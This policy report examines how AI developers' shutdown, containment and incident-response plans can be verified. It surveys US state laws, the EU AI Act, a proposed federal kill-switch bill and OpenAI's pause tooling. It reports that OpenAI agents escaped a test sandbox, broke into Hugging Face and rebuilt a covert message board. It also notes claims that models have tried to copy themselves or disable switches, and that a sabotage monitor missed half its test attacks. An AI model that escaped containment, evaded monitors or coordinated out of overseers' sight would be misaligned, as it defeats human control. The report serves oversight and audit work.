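# Evidence standards for AI developers' shutdown, containment and incident-response plans

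## What the plans contain and what would count as evidence

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, say they can intervene if one of those models causes harm or starts to act outside its limits. Their plans cover how staff would notice the problem, who would choose a response, how engineers would restrict the model or shut it down, and how normal service would resume. Developers publish some of this in safety frameworks and blog posts and keep the rest private. Regulators, auditors and the companies' own board members therefore have to work out how to tell whether a developer can shut its model down as it says.

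*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The problem became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Later that month, members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and two more bills on controlling AI systems followed in September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. California's governor asked experts to recommend emergency shutoffs and independent checks of whether they work, according to Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*. By then, the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards had searched the public material of five large developers and found few containment protocols ready for an emergency (Assodigitale,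 *Studio*, 2026).

### Incident response, shutdown and containment

An incident-response plan is a prepared procedure for detecting a harmful event that involves an AI system, deciding what to do, limiting the damage and recovering. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, borrowed the idea from cybersecurity and divided the work into preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. They want the written plan to list the scenarios that call for action, the members of the response team, the decisions each member is responsible for, and the triggers, which are observable conditions that require a person or an automatic system to act. In one of their examples, the trigger is clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer then calls an emergency meeting, restricts the model to a short list of safety-critical customers, and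 moves everyone else back to the previous generation of the model until engineers have fixed the problem.

Shutdown means stopping a model from running, in one deployment or everywhere the developer controls it. Politicians and journalists usually say "kill switch", a looser term. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) applies it to any mechanism that lets an organisation rapidly halt the processes it believes are contributing to a harmful event, from disconnecting a single chip to disconnecting a whole data centre. O'Brien and colleagues list shutdown options ranging from withdrawing a model from the market to destroying it. Because the meaning of "shutdown" can vary this much, an auditor should establish what the developer means by it before asking for proof.

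Containment means restricting what a model can reach or do, both before and during an incident. Before an incident, it means keeping the model in a sandbox, a closed environment cut off from the internet and other systems. During one, it means revoking permissions the model already had. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses the word only for measures that halt an incident already under way. He treats removing the threat as a separate step, because lifting the restrictions without removing the cause puts the responder back at the start. Guidelight, as reported by Inc. Russia, defines a containment plan as a protocol that takes effect once a developer catches a model trying to evade control. The plan sets out in advance which permissions the developer will revoke, who may keep using the model and on what terms, and when the developer will take it offline entirely.

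Shutdown, containment and incident response overlap a good deal. Shutdown is the most extreme form of containment, and an incident-response plan might call for either. But a developer can have one without the others. It might have a strong sandbox but no plan for a model that escapes it, or a reliable off switch that nobody has clear authority to use. There is some reason to worry about the second case. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, reconstructed the control structure of a generic frontier developer from published frameworks, risk reports and legislation. They found someone named as having authority to expand a deployment, but nobody named as having authority to pause or restrict one. They add that a company may well have such a person without disclosing it.

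All of these plans guard against what the field calls loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* ties the term to an inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Carlucci and colleagues, writing about models that developers use internally, say the people in charge must be able to constrain, audit, reverse or halt what the model is doing before serious harm results. That time limit makes a claim of control harder to support but easier to test. A developer that can always stop its model, but not until the next morning, has control under the first definition but may not under the second.

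### The list of actions

Most discussions of response actions go back to the list in *Deployment corrections* by O'Brien and colleagues, which sorts the options into five groups. That list drew heavily on earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues.

| Group | What the developer does | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Suspends accounts or blocks groups; or cuts off everyone except an approved list | Known abusers; an approved list helps when the abusers are unknown or numerous |
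| Frequency | Caps the number of prompts, calls, users or applications | Harm that depends on volume, such as mass misinformation |
| Capabilities and features | Filters outputs, shortens the text a model can handle at once, withdraws customers' ability to retrain it, limits its autonomy | Specific dangerous content, such as pathogen designs |
| Uses | Bars high-stakes applications; removes tools such as web browsing | Settings where a failure would do great damage |
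| Shutdown | Withdraws the model, cuts its power, destroys it, or bars its return until an independent review | Severe harm that narrower limits cannot stop |

O'Brien and colleagues treat rollback, the return to an earlier version, mainly as a fallback for customers who would otherwise lose service. It helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault. If the developer cannot tell whether older versions share the fault, O'Brien and colleagues recommend withdrawing those too.

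Developers need many partial measures because full withdrawal is expensive, and a company may hesitate over it for too long. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been around long enough for other businesses to depend on it. Withdrawing a model that runs inside thousands of products breaks those products and may send the customers to a competitor. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to write these restrictions into customer contracts and agree on backup systems in advance.

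Some actions have to be automatic. If a human has to approve each block, a filter may act only after a pathogen design has reached the user. O'Brien and colleagues would also keep a manual route for dangers that no one foresaw when writing the automatic triggers, and they raise the possibility of letting several people use it, much as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can halt production. For accidents, such as automated systems interacting too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher favours automatic circuit-breakers that reset quickly. For a system that is actively working to undermine control, he favours deliberate, authorised steps of increasing severity, because such a system adapts.

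The 2023 list assumes that customers use the model through an interface. An agent that writes code or runs experiments inside the developer has no customer account to suspend, and it may be much closer to sensitive systems. Most of the actions that developers have added since then concern such agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded to the July incident. It paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It then put stronger sandboxes around workloads that run untrusted code, cut higher-risk workloads off from the internet and reduced standing privileges. The most serious alerts now page the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that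 the alert is false.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* announced a tool for carrying out such a pause. Every research job gets an identifier from a central service and sends it to the inference engine (the software and chips that run the model) with each request for model output. The engine then checks with the central service whether the job may continue, and refuses the request if someone has stopped the job. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, the refusal can take up to 35 seconds to take effect after the stop instruction because permissions are stored temporarily, and the engines refuse every request if the central service fails. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that OpenAI put the check in the engines because research code varies from team to team and changes constantly.

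Stopping an agent does not reverse what it has already done. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. The payment may still go through after the agent is stopped. The newspaper also cites August guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that ending an agent's own process may not be enough, so an emergency control may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the machines that run their models. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that in OpenAI's system, the research program around a model can keep running after the model has stopped responding. A plan therefore needs some way to check separately that the model has stopped and that the harm has stopped.

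### Where the model runs

The scope of a shutdown claim depends on which machines it covers. A frontier model typically runs in several places at once, and the developer has more control over some than others.

Research and training clusters belong to the developer or run under its direction, so in principle it can stop anything there, but it has to know what is running. OpenAI described its research workloads as decentralised, and built Control Room for them first because it judged the need greatest there. Internal agents that write code or manage infrastructure run within the same boundary, but their changes to code and systems remain after the agents stop, and finding those changes can take weeks even when stopping the agent takes seconds.

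The public service is easier to shut down. Raj reports that OpenAI's serving systems are more centralised and already had tools for taking a model down. Nearly everything on the 2023 list works here, because every customer request passes through an interface that the developer operates.

Cloud partners complicate these plans. Some hold a copy of the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model, while others supply only the computers. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to settle emergency procedures with both kinds of partner in advance. Feldgoise and colleagues note that an organisation other than the developer may have technical control over a given switch. They recommend that anyone about to order a stop first find out where the incident originates, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to verify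 that it worked. If a cloud company controls the measure, the developer's evidence ought to include a phone number, a contract and some sign that the company will act on a call at night.

Once a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download, or a thief has taken them, the developer can shut down its own service but not the copies. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because restrictions on them are largely unenforceable. In one of their scenarios, people use a leaked model to devise attacks on the filters of another, more careful developer, which ends up withdrawing its own product.

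Cutting the electricity is a poor solution to these problems. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that US authorities could not lawfully cut power to an escaped system fast enough. They would first have to locate the hardware, and cutting its grid connection might not stop it. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. A developer can power down its own machines, but this does not let it stop copies running on anyone else's. A developer that says it can shut its model down "everywhere" should therefore list the places this covers and the copies it leaves out.

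### Plan, capability, test and performance

"We can shut it down" can mean that a plan exists, that the means to carry it out exist, that someone has tested those means, or that they worked in a real emergency. People often confuse these four claims.

In an office building, the written fire procedure is a plan, and the smoke detectors and alarm bell are a capability. Setting off a detector once a quarter and timing how long the staff take to reach the street is a test. If the kitchen catches fire one evening, the bell rings and everyone gets out, that is performance. Evidence of one does not establish the next. The procedure may describe a bell that the electrician never connected. A working bell may be too faint for the top floor, which nobody learns until they ring it, and a drill at eleven in the morning reveals little about a fire at night. A good outcome also does not establish that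 there was a plan, because people sometimes escape from a building with no procedure when one of them happens to smell smoke.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a plan, so an outsider can learn from it who receives the alert and what the company expects of them, but not whether they would halt an expensive training run at three in the morning on an ambiguous signal.

Control Room is a capability, and OpenAI describes it specifically enough to test. But CIOL observes that the company has released no independent performance results, no count of the jobs it has stopped and no figure for false alarms. The 35 seconds also cover only the last part of the response, after the time taken to detect a problem and decide to stop. In August OpenAI said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors picking up something of concern. If that target and the 30-minute rule still hold, and both periods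 run to their limit, a stop could take about an hour, plus any delay before the monitors noticed the problem.

Anthropic has tested the monitoring of its own models, which is meant to flag sabotage so that the company can stall risky actions and alert a human. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports the results. Anthropic devised 40 simulated attacks and ran the monitoring on them ten times. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since patched. Though unflattering, these results are much better evidence than a confident description would have been, because a reader can use them to work out roughly how far to trust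 the monitor. They cover detection, but not how quickly anyone would stop the model after an alert.

Evidence of performance is the hardest to get and the easiest to overstate. According to Assodigitale, an OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company has a process for restricting permissions, suspending workloads or taking a model offline, and that it has used it. The spokesperson was claiming a plan, a capability and a performance. The claim may well be true, given the pauses that OpenAI announced in August. But when a company suspends its own training, with time to think, it shows that it is willing to stop and that its engineers know how. It doesn't show whether they could halt an agent that was in the middle of an attack and had found a way around the usual controls. To judge that, an outsider would need the log showing when the alert came, who made the decision, when the last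 request went through, and what was still running afterwards.

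## What laws require developers to show

So far, none of the laws written for frontier AI requires a developer to time a shutdown and show anyone the result. Most require the developer to describe how it would respond to an incident, and penalise it if it departs from that description. Several times, legislators have drafted stronger duties and then dropped them.

### California, New York and Illinois

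In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have created an explicit shutdown duty, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have needed the ability to shut the model down fully and promptly. The bill defined a full shutdown as halting the training and every copy or modified version under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to write down the conditions for a shutdown and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a new approach. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill that followed as much narrower and focused on transparency.

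That bill became the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write, implement, comply with and publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they approach ten subjects, including identifying and responding to critical safety incidents and managing the risk from models used inside the company, such as a model getting around oversight. The law does not mention shutdown, containment or drills, and according to the committee's analysis it prescribes no particular standards for what a developer discloses. A company could probably meet the incident-response requirement with a paragraph saying that senior staff will meet and choose a proportionate response.

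Under the law, a large developer that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. If a developer commits in its framework to a shutdown drill every quarter, skipping one is a violation. But a developer that commits to nothing measurable has little to violate, so the law gives cautious developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. The penalty is also small. For each violation, it is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

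Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July break-in at Hugging Face probably would not qualify. No one has reported an injury, and the agents were taking part in an evaluation that prompted them to carry out advanced attacks, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. Developers may therefore never report a serious containment failure to the state.

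New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and a substantial amendment the following March, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's thresholds and its ten subjects, with three main differences:

- The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject.
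- The developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, counted from when it has reason to believe that one occurred. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.
- Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

New York also created an office that can write rules and may consider further reporting requirements, including for information gathered after an incident. The office could plausibly require developers to report the results of drills they have held. It is less clear whether it could require them to hold drills, because that part of the act concerns reporting and publication.

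New York and California both considered stronger evidence requirements and dropped them. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a 2025 version that required developers to record their tests of a model in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The amended act has no such requirement. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the bill as first introduced would also have required large developers to hire outside auditors, but lawmakers removed this before passage. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes annual audits starting in 2030, a date meant to give a young auditing industry time to grow. By September 2025, lawmakers had removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

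Illinois then revived the audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first in the United States to mandate third-party audits of large AI developers. Its thresholds and ten subjects match California's, and its penalties and reporting deadlines match New York's. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

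Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That is fair if verification means checking whether the developer wrote a framework and followed it, since the audit covers compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency. If the framework says that engineers test the shutdown path twice a year, the auditor should look for two test records. But if it says only that the developer maintains appropriate response procedures, the auditor might report substantial compliance after finding that written procedures exist.

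The Illinois audit may reveal more about who can order a stop. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has appointed senior people to carry out the framework and given them real power. Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents to search for who could order a stop, but an Illinois auditor can read the unredacted versions.

### The European Union

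The EU AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). The provider must also reduce systemic risks, secure the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

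Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. The article does not require the provider to show in advance that it could comply.

The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) turns Article 55 into specific commitments. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act. They must write a framework, give it to the Commission, and publish a summary if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. If a model's risks become unacceptable, the signatory must act, for example by withdrawing the model.

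The code comes closer to requiring a demonstration than any of the state laws. A signatory's evaluations must establish whether its safety measures work as planned and whether someone could get around or disable them, including under deliberate attack. Independent evaluators must normally take part, though the code makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that search for qualified evaluators and find none. If a developer argues that its model is acceptably safe because a sandbox confines it, the code would require tests of the sandbox. It has no equivalent rule for the human side of a response, such as requiring developers to rehearse the decision to take a model offline or measure how long that takes.

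The code's reporting deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident. The developer then has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. A breach counts even if nobody is hurt, so an attack like the one in July would fit this list more easily than California's, provided the Act applied to the model involved.

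Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the person overseeing a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including the one on human oversight. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, after a postponement reported in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). From then on, the maker of a hiring tool will have a clearer legal duty to build and test an off switch than the developer of the frontier model it is built on.

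### The AI Kill Switch Act

US federal law has no equivalent to these requirements. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It is still a bill, so it does not yet bind anyone. The posted draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in (Virtualization Review, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*, 2026).

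The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power, at market prices, to develop. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through its cybersecurity agency, would revise these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year thereafter. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

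DHS would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

- stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing output;
- end users' access;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

This differs from the state laws, because a company with an excellent written plan but no working shutdown switch would break the rule. DHS would also have to consider a graduated set of measures, from slowing the model down to moving customers onto a backup or an earlier version. The bill calls these measures "deployment corrections", the term that O'Brien and colleagues used in 2023. It sets no time limit for any of them and, unlike SB 1047, doesn't specify whether "shut down" includes halting training.

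It also does not require a company to prove in advance that the capability works. The company must maintain it, and DHS must publish standards for shutting a system down, but those standards are voluntary. DHS could demand documents or open an investigation, and it might write a test into its rule, though the text does not require one. The only compulsory check comes after a real emergency order, so if DHS never issues one, it may never find out whether the capability works. Once a company confirms that it has obeyed an order, DHS must verify this through an audit, telemetry (the system's own operating data), an on-site inspection or another forensic review.

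DHS may issue an order once it determines, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. The term covers four kinds of event:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in economic damage;
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring or shutdown mechanisms;
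- loss of control, which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The order must be proportionate and may require any of the four actions above. The company must also preserve the model's weights and telemetry and notify users as far as practicable. It has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider the order and 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court, but asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order. A company must report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

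The bill's definition of a covered incident fits poorly with the events that prompted it. The loss-of-control category requires no harm, so read literally it could include an agent that keeps pursuing the wrong subtask. Yet the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face attack began in an internal evaluation. DHS could argue that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment, and OpenAI could argue that it didn't. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to that attack, a claim that would be easier to accept if the exclusion were clearer.

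After notice and a hearing, the bill would allow penalties of up to $2 million a day for a company that lacks the required capability and up to $20 million a day for one that violates the emergency provisions, for instance by defying an order. But a technical defect is not a violation if the company fixes it within 30 days of discovering it. Because the 30 days start only when someone discovers the fault, this protects a company that never tests its switch as well as one that tests it, finds a fault and repairs it. A company that never tests may not discover a fault until the day it needs the switch.

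One of critics' two main objections is that a capable model might resist the switch. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that a model might copy itself elsewhere, hide its motives or disable the switch, and adds that models have already tried all three. Lieu treats this danger as a reason to require the switch. That is a good reason to have one, but the switch could still fail against the systems that most need it. Requiring developers to test it against a model that is trying to evade shutdown would better address that concern.

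The other objection, reported in TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), is that federal shutdown orders could disrupt businesses that rely on these models. The sponsors' answer is mostly in the bill's text, which provides for gradual measures and backup systems and directs DHS to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes the rule. The sponsors also point out that the government has already cut off access to models with a cruder tool. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Roll Call reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

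### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Neither California nor New York requires an outside auditor. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a signatory that hires a weak auditor, or none, breaks no law.

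### Description and demonstration

These rules generally require developers to describe their plans more often than to demonstrate them. The clearest exception is the EU code, which requires tests of safety measures and usually involves outside evaluators. Illinois is a partial exception because its auditors will check whether a company did what it promised, but not necessarily whether the promised measures work. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to have an actual shutdown capability, but not to prove it until after an emergency. None of these rules requires frontier developers to rehearse their incident response, as nuclear regulators require of power plants.

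Requiring descriptions first is defensible. Regulators have no agreed test for a frontier shutdown, and a test written into law in 2025 might have covered only the public service and missed the internal agents that caused the trouble in 2026. Employees, journalists and the attorney general can also hold a company to a published plan. But knowing that the company complies with SB 53 tells a board member very little about whether it could stop a model at short notice. A safety lead who wants the law to do more can put measurable promises into the framework, such as a maximum time to stop and a schedule of drills, and all three states will then penalise the company for breaking them.

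| Instrument | Plan must exist | Plan must be public | Technical capability to shut down | Test required | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes, with redactions | No | Not of shutdown | No; the framework describes any use of third parties |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Yes, in detail | Yes, with redactions | No | Not of shutdown | No; the framework describes any use of third parties |
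| Illinois SB 315 (framework and audits from 2028) | Yes | Yes, with redactions | No | Not of shutdown | Annual audit of compliance |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories | Summary, where necessary | Only for high-risk systems | Yes, for the model and its safety measures; no shutdown drill | Usually, for model evaluations |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Not expressly | No | Yes | No | Only after a DHS order |
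| White House accord (voluntary) | Promise of internal controls | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty | Promise of an external auditor |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Yes | Yes, with redactions | Yes | Of the model's dangers; no shutdown drill | Annual audit from 2026 |

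## Breaking a plan into claims that can be tested

OpenAI has promised to "slow or stop" work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard if continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk. It would be hard to detect a breach of this promise, because OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable and which safeguards are sufficient, and it could arguably comply by slowing a training run for a day. Someone has to rewrite a commitment like this before an auditor can test it.

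A plan might say, "We can restrict access to our models in an emergency." For this to help, someone or something has to notice the emergency, and someone has to have the authority to act. The control has to work, reach every running copy of the model, and keep those copies stopped. Stopping them shouldn't do more damage than it prevents, and nobody should turn the model back on until engineers have fixed the problem. The sentence therefore contains at least seven claims, any one of which could be false even if the others are true.

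### Seven claims

Each claim needs a trigger, an owner (the one person responsible for it), a deadline, a measure, and a result that would prove it false. The table gives these for an invented company that runs 1,000 copies of a model as coding agents on its own machines and also sells access to the model. The numbers are illustrations, not recommendations.

| Claim | Trigger | Owner | Deadline | Measure | False if |
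|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: monitors notice an agent reaching the internet | First connection to an unapproved address | Head of monitoring | 10 minutes after the connection | Time from a planted test connection to the alert | A planted connection raises no alert within 10 minutes |
| Authority: the engineer on call can order a stop alone | The alert | Incident lead, with a named deputy | 30 minutes after the alert | Time from the alert to a recorded decision | The engineer has to ask for permission, or 30 minutes pass without a decision |
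| Execution: the order stops the agents | The recorded order | Head of infrastructure | 5 minutes after the order | Time of the last action by a targeted agent | A targeted agent acts after 5 minutes |
| Coverage: the order reaches every copy | The recorded order | Keeper of the model inventory | 5 minutes after the order | Stopped jobs compared with network and power records | The records reveal a copy missing from the inventory |
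| Staying stopped: no copy resumes by itself | Confirmation of the stop | Head of security | Until someone approves a restart | Attempts to restart through scheduled jobs and old passwords | Any attempt succeeds |
| Side effects: essential customers keep their service | The recorded order | Head of operations | Backup running within 15 minutes | Length of each customer's outage | A customer on the protected list waits longer than 15 minutes |
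| Restart: work resumes only after a repair | A request to resume | A senior manager from outside the project | Before any job restarts | A repeat of the attack that caused the stop | A job resumes before the repaired system has withstood that attack |

A trigger has to be something a person or a machine can observe. If the trigger is "a serious loss of control", staff may argue during the emergency about whether the loss is serious. A more specific trigger, such as an agent using a password that nobody gave it, is easier to agree on. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was developing more specific triggers, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.

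A developer can arrange to stay just below a sharp threshold. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows a remedy from banking regulation. In this scheme, measurements taken over weeks or months set the ordinary level of safeguards, and a dangerous test result that crosses a threshold declared in advance tightens them immediately.

Mehta also stresses that discovering a risk is different from acting on it, and wants someone to be responsible for the response before an incident happens. In its report, OpenAI promises to settle who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a return to normal. An auditor should ask for a list showing which job title holds each of these responsibilities. If an alert goes to three teams and the plan names no individual, each team may assume that another is dealing with it.

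The last column is usually the hardest to fill in, and filling it in exposes claims that are true but useless. In July, OpenAI's test workloads had no direct internet access, as intended, but the agents reached the internet through an internal service that fetched software packages from outside. An honest audit would have confirmed the claim "Our agents have no direct internet access", but the claim "No agent can send a request to the internet by any route" was false, and a good tester might have shown that. A claim should therefore describe the result people want rather than the control they hope will produce it.

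Coverage and staying stopped are easy to overlook because a stop can look complete when it isn't. According to OpenAI's report, staff had reported by 23 July that all workloads using the family of research models behind the attack were shut down, but on 29 July they shut down another version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic. The table therefore includes a check of the inventory against network and power records, which don't depend on anyone having listed the copy. On staying stopped, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that when engineers rebuilt the package service in early July, this erased a message board that agents had improvised there. Agents had put up a new one by 8 July.

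Restart conditions should be just as precise. A tester cannot check a condition such as "We will resume when we are confident." In August, OpenAI kept many workloads paused until engineers had moved them to environments that met a new security standard. That condition is better because a tester can check whether each workload meets the standard.

### Response time

The first three deadlines combine into one figure:

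response time = time to detect + time to decide + time to stop

Detection time should run from the first harmful action. A company that measures from the alert leaves out the period when nobody knew anything was wrong, which may be the longest part.

Suppose the invented company's 1,000 agents each take two actions a minute, such as running a command or sending a request, for a total of 2,000 actions a minute. If the company needs 10 minutes to detect the problem, 30 to decide and 5 to stop, the agents take 2,000 × 45 = 90,000 actions before the last one halts. If software makes the decision at once, they take 2,000 × 15 = 30,000.

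| Arrangement | Response time | Actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides, 5-minute stop | 45 minutes | 90,000 |
| A person decides, 35-second stop | about 40.6 minutes | about 81,000 |
| Software decides, 5-minute stop | 15 minutes | 30,000 |
| Software decides, 35-second stop | about 10.6 minutes | about 21,000 |

The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI's Control Room. In this example, a switch that fast prevents about 9,000 actions if a person still takes half an hour to use it, while removing that half-hour delay prevents 60,000. Once software makes the decision instead of a person, detection takes up most of the remaining time, so a better monitor becomes the most valuable improvement.

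The calculation counts every action equally, although one irreversible action in the first minute could matter more than the other 89,999. An agent might delete the only backup, or send a copy of the model's weights to a machine the company doesn't control. No realistic response time is short enough to stop such actions, so the company has to prevent them beforehand, for example by requiring a person to approve them. The plan then needs a further claim that agents cannot get around the approval.

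It also assumes that the number of agents stays fixed. If the agents can start new ones and their number doubles every 10 minutes, the 45-minute response allows about 624,000 actions and the 15-minute response about 53,000. The slower response then allows about twelve times as many actions as the faster one, instead of three times as many.

A company that usually takes 30 minutes to decide how to respond may take three hours on a public holiday, so a board should ask for the slowest times as well as the typical one. Detection times also leave out attacks that never set off an alert, so the company should report the share of attacks its monitor catches alongside the speed. A monitor that catches half of all attacks within 10 minutes may miss the other half entirely.

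### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI requires responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. They are on call at any hour and may end the experiment without waiting. Because they have to prove that it's safe to continue, the work stops if the evidence is ambiguous. Many plans would instead ask responders to prove danger before they interrupt expensive work.

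Some coverage, including that of Digital Trends, describes the rule alongside a letter that OpenAI sent to members of Congress. OpenAI had already told reporters about the rule on 18 August (Fortune, 2026). In the letter, OpenAI said its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) dates the letter to 2 September, but Casar (2026), the congressman who received it, refers in his reply to a response of 31 August.

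Most of the rule fits the table above. The trigger is a severe alert, such as one for a violated critical security boundary. The deadline is 30 minutes after the page, and the rule has failed if the activity is still running at minute 31 and nobody has shown the alert to be false. OpenAI has assigned the duty to teams and has not published an individual owner's name or job title. Outsiders also cannot measure compliance without the company's log of alerts and pauses.

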